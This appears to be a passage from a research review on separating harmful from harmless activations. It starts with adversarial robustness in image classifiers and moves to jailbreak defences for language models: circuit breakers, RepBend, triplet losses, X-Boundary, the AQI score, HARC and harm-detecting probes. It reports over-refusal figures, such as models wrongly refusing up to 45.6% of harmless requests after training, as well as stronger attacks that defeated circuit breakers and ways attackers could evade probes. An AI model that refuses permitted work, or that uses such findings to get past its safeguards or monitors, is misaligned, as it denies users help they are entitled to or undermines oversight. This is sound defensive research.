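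These differences appear even when every class has the same number of training images, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that adversarial training widens them. According to *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced errors on attacked images less for cats and dogs than for cars and ships, and increased errors on unaltered images more.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *DAFA* that classes with a smaller average distance to the others tended to have lower robust accuracy. In a network trained with TRADES, cats had the lowest robust accuracy of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and attacks mostly caused the network to misclassify them as similar animals such as dogs. The variance within a class showed no such relationship with robust accuracy. This is evidence against density as the main explanation, although a moderate correlation would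 be easy to miss with only ten classes.

Su and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on their collapsed networks produced some labels much more often than others, and on CIFAR-100 never produced some labels. This imbalance does not match Papyan and colleagues' argument that in a fully collapsed network, no two classes are more easily confused than any other two, because all the class centres are equally far apart.

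Lee and colleagues also varied the classes in the training data. They trained one network to distinguish cats from four other kinds of animal, and another to distinguish the same cats from four kinds of vehicle. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. In a similar test with two classes at a time, birds were easiest to classify robustly against trucks, the most distant of the three classes tested, followed by horses and then deer, the closest.

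These experiments are better evidence of causation than a correlation across ten classes, because the pictures of cats stayed the same. But replacing dogs with trucks changes the pictures in the other class as well as the distances in latent space. It could be harder to make the network misclassify cats as trucks simply because an attacker has to change more pixels to make a cat resemble a truck. A loss that moves the centres for cats and dogs apart in latent space doesn't change how similar their pictures are.

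## Experiments on separating harmful from harmless content in language models

Since 2024, researchers have applied the same idea to chatbots built on large language models, where the two classes are harmful and harmless content in the user's request or the model's reply. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each of its layers computes a vector for every token. These vectors, called hidden activations, take the place of an image classifier's features. The attacker changes the wording of a request instead of the pixels of an image, and succeeds if the model gives help that its developer has forbidden. Such a request is called a jailbreak.

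### Where the analogy breaks down

Text has no agreed equivalent of the perturbation budget ε. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no meaningful perturbation limit exists for jailbreaks. An attack on an image classifier has to be small because replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label. A harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the request looked like, so researchers usually let the attacker submit any text.

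The margin inequality can't provide a certificate without a way to measure changes to the input, even if the transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant.

Attack success is also harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers, whose labels are either right or wrong. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge the replies. Rando and colleagues warn that many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless.

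An image classifier's label follows directly from the position of its features, whereas a language model writes its reply one token at a time, and its activations for harmful and harmless requests can lie far apart without causing it to refuse.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a model to disrupt its own harmful activations. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and ran the same text through both. If z is the original activation and z′ the new one, the loss is

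c₁ · max(0, cos(z_harmful, z′_harmful)) + c₂ · ‖z_harmless − z′_harmless‖,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first term moves harmful activations away from their old positions until they are at right angles to them. The second keeps harmless activations where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weights.

Suppose a harmful text originally has the activation (1, 0). Moving it to (0.6, 0.8) lowers the first term from 1 to 0.6, and moving it to (0, 1) lowers it to zero. Moving it to (0, 10) also gives zero, so lengthening the vector does not lower the loss further. But the loss includes no comparison between harmful and harmless texts, so if a harmless text is already at (0, 1), the harmful one can move to the same point without increasing the loss.

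Zou and colleagues tested two small open models on ten sets of harmful requests, nine of which included attacks. On average, Mistral 7B complied with 76.7% of the requests before training and 9.8% afterwards, while Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Ordinary ability hardly changed, with the average score on knowledge and reasoning tests staying at 65.4% for Mistral and falling from 68.8% to 68.3% for Llama. However, Llama wrongly refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. The protection was strongest for kinds of harm close to those in the training data.

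In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) independently re-tested circuit breakers with stronger attacks. Their attacks succeeded 100% of the time in a setting where Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of at most 16%.

### Representation bending

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, proposed a loss with four terms, called RepBend:

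½‖z′_harmless − z_harmless‖ − α‖z′_harmful − z_harmful‖ − β · S + γ · KL.

The first term keeps harmless activations in place, and the second pushes harmful ones away from their old positions. The third term increases S, the average cosine similarity between the new activations of harmful requests, so that they point in similar directions, which should make refusals more consistent. The KL term penalises changes in the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text, which protects its ordinary ability.

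The second term has no lower limit, so moving a harmful activation by 1,000 units always lowers it more than moving the activation by 100, however well separated the classes already are. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that training can therefore diverge unless it is stopped at the right time. Circuit breakers avoid this problem because their first term cannot fall below zero.

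Yousefpour and colleagues retrained circuit breakers in their own set-up for comparison. The table gives average attack success over eight benchmarks, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered, and the average score on eight tests of general ability.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
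| Mistral 7B | Original | 60.6% | 85.8% | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 19.2% | 86.9% | 59.0 |
| Mistral 7B | RepBend | 3.2% | 84.9% | 57.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 34.0% | 85.1% | 67.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 8.6% | 84.4% | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | RepBend | 3.1% | 84.1% | 65.9 |

The loss of ability may be larger than these averages suggest. Simko and colleagues found that the released RepBend version of Llama scored 49.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.4% for the original model. On a test that asks for truthful written answers, the score fell from 46.4% to 2.1%. GSM8K is one of the eight tests in Yousefpour and colleagues' average, so a 26-point drop on it would by itself lower the average by 3.3 points. Yousefpour and colleagues reported a fall of only 1.2 points, so either other scores rose or the two groups ran the tests differently.

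Yousefpour and colleagues also measured the activations of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. RepBend increased the average Euclidean distance between the two groups, especially in the later layers. That distance depends on the scale of the activations, which RepBend's loss can inflate. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how little two distributions overlap, also rose. But in a two-dimensional plot, the original model's harmful and harmless prompts formed two clusters, which RepBend broke up. RepBend appears to have increased the distance between the classes without making them denser.

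### Losses that compare the two classes

Simko and colleagues point out that neither earlier loss explicitly pushes harmful and harmless activations apart. They adapted the triplet loss, which Mao and colleagues had used on images. If m is the average of the new harmful activations in a batch, their loss for a harmless text is

max(0, ‖z′ − z‖ − ‖z′ − m‖ + margin),

with a distance that in practice mixes Euclidean length and angle. The loss reaches zero once the activation is closer to its old position than to the harmful average by the required margin. A matching term for harmful text pulls it towards m and away from its old position.

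They also trained a version without ‖z′ − m‖, the only term that separates the two classes directly. The table shows how two automatic judges scored Llama 3 8B under attacks on its input vectors.

| Training | Attack success, StrongREJECT judge | Attack success, HarmBench judge | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90.2% | 100% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 29.3% | 90.2% | 75.4% |
| RepBend | 39.0% | 73.2% | 49.1% |
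| Triplet loss without the separation term | 7.3% | 78.0% | 73.8% |
| Full triplet loss | 12.2% | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Full triplet loss with adversarial training | 4.9% | 75.6% | 74.9% |

The two judges give conflicting results on whether the separation term helps. The test had only 41 requests, so 7.3% and 12.2% are three and five successes, and chance could explain the difference. Under an attack on the text itself, the term lowered the success rate from 1.4% to zero according to both judges, which is also a tiny change. Simko and colleagues call the term important, partly because the full loss gives slightly more consistent results on translated and oddly capitalised text, but most of the improvement over circuit breakers was present without the term.

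The judges differ so much because the HarmBench judge tends to label a reply harmful if it begins by complying, even when the rest is nonsense. Disrupting a model's activations often produces such replies.

Separation has a clearer benefit for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how methamphetamine damages the body. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found that after circuit-breaker training the activations for many of these borderline requests lay among the harmful ones. They kept the two circuit-breaker terms and added

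max(0, cos(z′_refusal, z_borderline)),

which pushes the activations of refusals to a right angle with those of borderline harmless text. It uses refusals because the other terms move most harmful activations towards them. The table averages the results over three attacks that span several messages and over four sets of harmless requests.

| Model | Attack success: original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary | Wrongly refused: original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
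| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 9.0% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 34.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2% | 11.0% | 13.7% | 8.2% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 12.8% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 45.6% | 19.8% |

X-Boundary was no more robust than circuit breakers on any of the three models, but it refused less than half as many harmless requests. Some of that reduction may come from including borderline requests among the texts whose activations the loss is designed to preserve.

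*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) pushes apart the representations of toxic prompts and prompts that only sound toxic at a middle layer before safety training begins, so that learning to refuse the toxic prompts has less effect on the others. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar loss for the same purpose at the final layer, alongside ordinary training on example replies.

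*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) is closer to the class-centre losses used for images. It works on the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Safe and unsafe reasoning each have a centre, and a third centre between them is for reasoning in which the model reconsiders.

### The Alignment Quality Index

If safety training separates harmful from harmless activations, measuring that separation might test a model's safety without judging its replies. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) proposed a score based on this idea in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*. They first combine each text's activations from all layers into one vector, using layer weights trained to push safe and unsafe texts apart. The language model stays unchanged.

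Let n be the number of texts, D the distance between the safe and unsafe centres, and W the sum of the squared distances from each text to its own centre. One part of the score is the inverse of the Xie–Beni index,

1/XBI = nD²/W.

The other is the Calinski–Harabasz index,

CHI = (n − 2) · B/W,

where B adds up, over all texts, the squared distance from the text's class centre to the overall centre. The AQI is a weighted average of the two, with equal weights by default.

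Both parts measure separation relative to spread, so multiplying every activation by the same factor changes neither. Layouts A and C from the example with frogs and cats both score 45, and layout B, with its wider classes, scores 7.2. Borah and colleagues describe the first part as local and the second as global. But for two classes of equal size, CHI equals (n − 2)/4 times 1/XBI, so the two parts contain the same information. With 1,000 texts, CHI is about 250 times as large as 1/XBI and determines almost the whole score unless the parts are rescaled.

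The next table compares the AQI with two automatic judges' ratings for versions of Llama 2 7B, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

| Model or test | AQI | G-Eval | Second judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning without safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
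| DPO, tested with attack prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| DPO, then fine-tuned on ordinary chats | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| DPO, with more random word choice | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

In the first four rows, the AQI closely tracks the judges' scores, and Borah and colleagues report correlations of 0.76 to 0.87 with G-Eval and the other judge. But four conditions on one base model are a small sample, and two of them use the same network.

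The AQI and the judges disagree in the last three rows. Borah and colleagues take this as evidence that the AQI reveals hidden flaws, but they did not check whether the model with the lower score later behaved worse. The last row suggests that the AQI can also miss flaws. Users would receive much worse replies, but the AQI barely changes because it depends only on activations computed before the model picks its words.

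The choice of texts is a further weakness. The safe prompts are questions from a general-knowledge test, such as what the official language of Suriname is. The unsafe ones are requests for hate speech or help with crimes. A model could separate these by topic alone, without representing harm. The borderline requests that circuit breakers handled poorly would be a harder test. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic can create spurious clusters, and that scores from different model families are not comparable.

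Newer papers report similar associations. In *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), several kinds of safety training increased the distance between safe and harmful prompts in a Qwen model. The paper uses that distance as its measure of robustness, so the result cannot show that distance predicts robustness. *Q-realign* (2026) found that later fine-tuning made the separation less distinct while harmful replies became more common. Both changes could result from the model losing its safety training.

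In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained three models with DPO and then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions, which raised the success rate of one attack from 2.7% to 43.6%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tries to prevent this loss of robustness by preserving the existing arrangement of activations during fine-tuning instead of creating a new one.

### Detecting harm without refusing

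A model can separate harmful from harmless requests internally and still answer the harmful ones. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip some layers to save computation, trained a simple classifier, or probe, to detect harmful intent from the activations. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were on the harmful side of the probe's boundary at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer. *Minionese* (2026) found the same gap in languages with little training data, where probes still detected harm under attacks that often succeeded.

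Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, attribute the gap to two distinct directions in the activations. They computed each by subtracting the average activation for 300 harmless prompts from the average for 300 harmful ones. The difference reflects harmfulness when measured at the end of the user's request, and refusal when measured just after it, where the model is about to reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. One type of jailbreak suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact, so moving harmful and harmless requests further apart along the harmfulness direction alone would not have stopped it.

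Their loss therefore ties the directions together. If p and q are the cosines of the activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions, a harmful prompt has the loss

max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q),

where m is a margin, and a harmless one has max(0, p) + max(0, q). The same loss applies to the start of the reply, because harm sometimes becomes detectable only there. Chua and colleagues report that this cut average attack success by a factor of 4.7 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with fewer wrongful refusals than the original models. They considered only attackers who can send text and have no access to the model's weights.

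A separate detector avoids the gap, since its label can directly decide whether to block a request. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trains a text encoder for this purpose, which brings the problem back to ordinary classification. Its loss is

log(1 + Σ exp[λ(s_n − s_p)]),

where s_p is the cosine similarity of two prompts from the same class, s_n that of two prompts from different classes, λ a constant, and the sum runs over all combinations in the batch.

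A detector can also use the activations of an ordinary model. Zou and colleagues trained a probe on them and stopped the reply whenever it flagged a token as harmful. Over five tests, this reduced Llama 3 8B's average compliance from 32.6% to 6.8%. Circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%, so most of the reduction did not require changing the activations. Guan and colleagues found that monitors that read only the text were even more accurate, though they took more compute to run. The attackers in Zou and colleagues' test did not know about the probe, and an attacker who did could try to evade it too.
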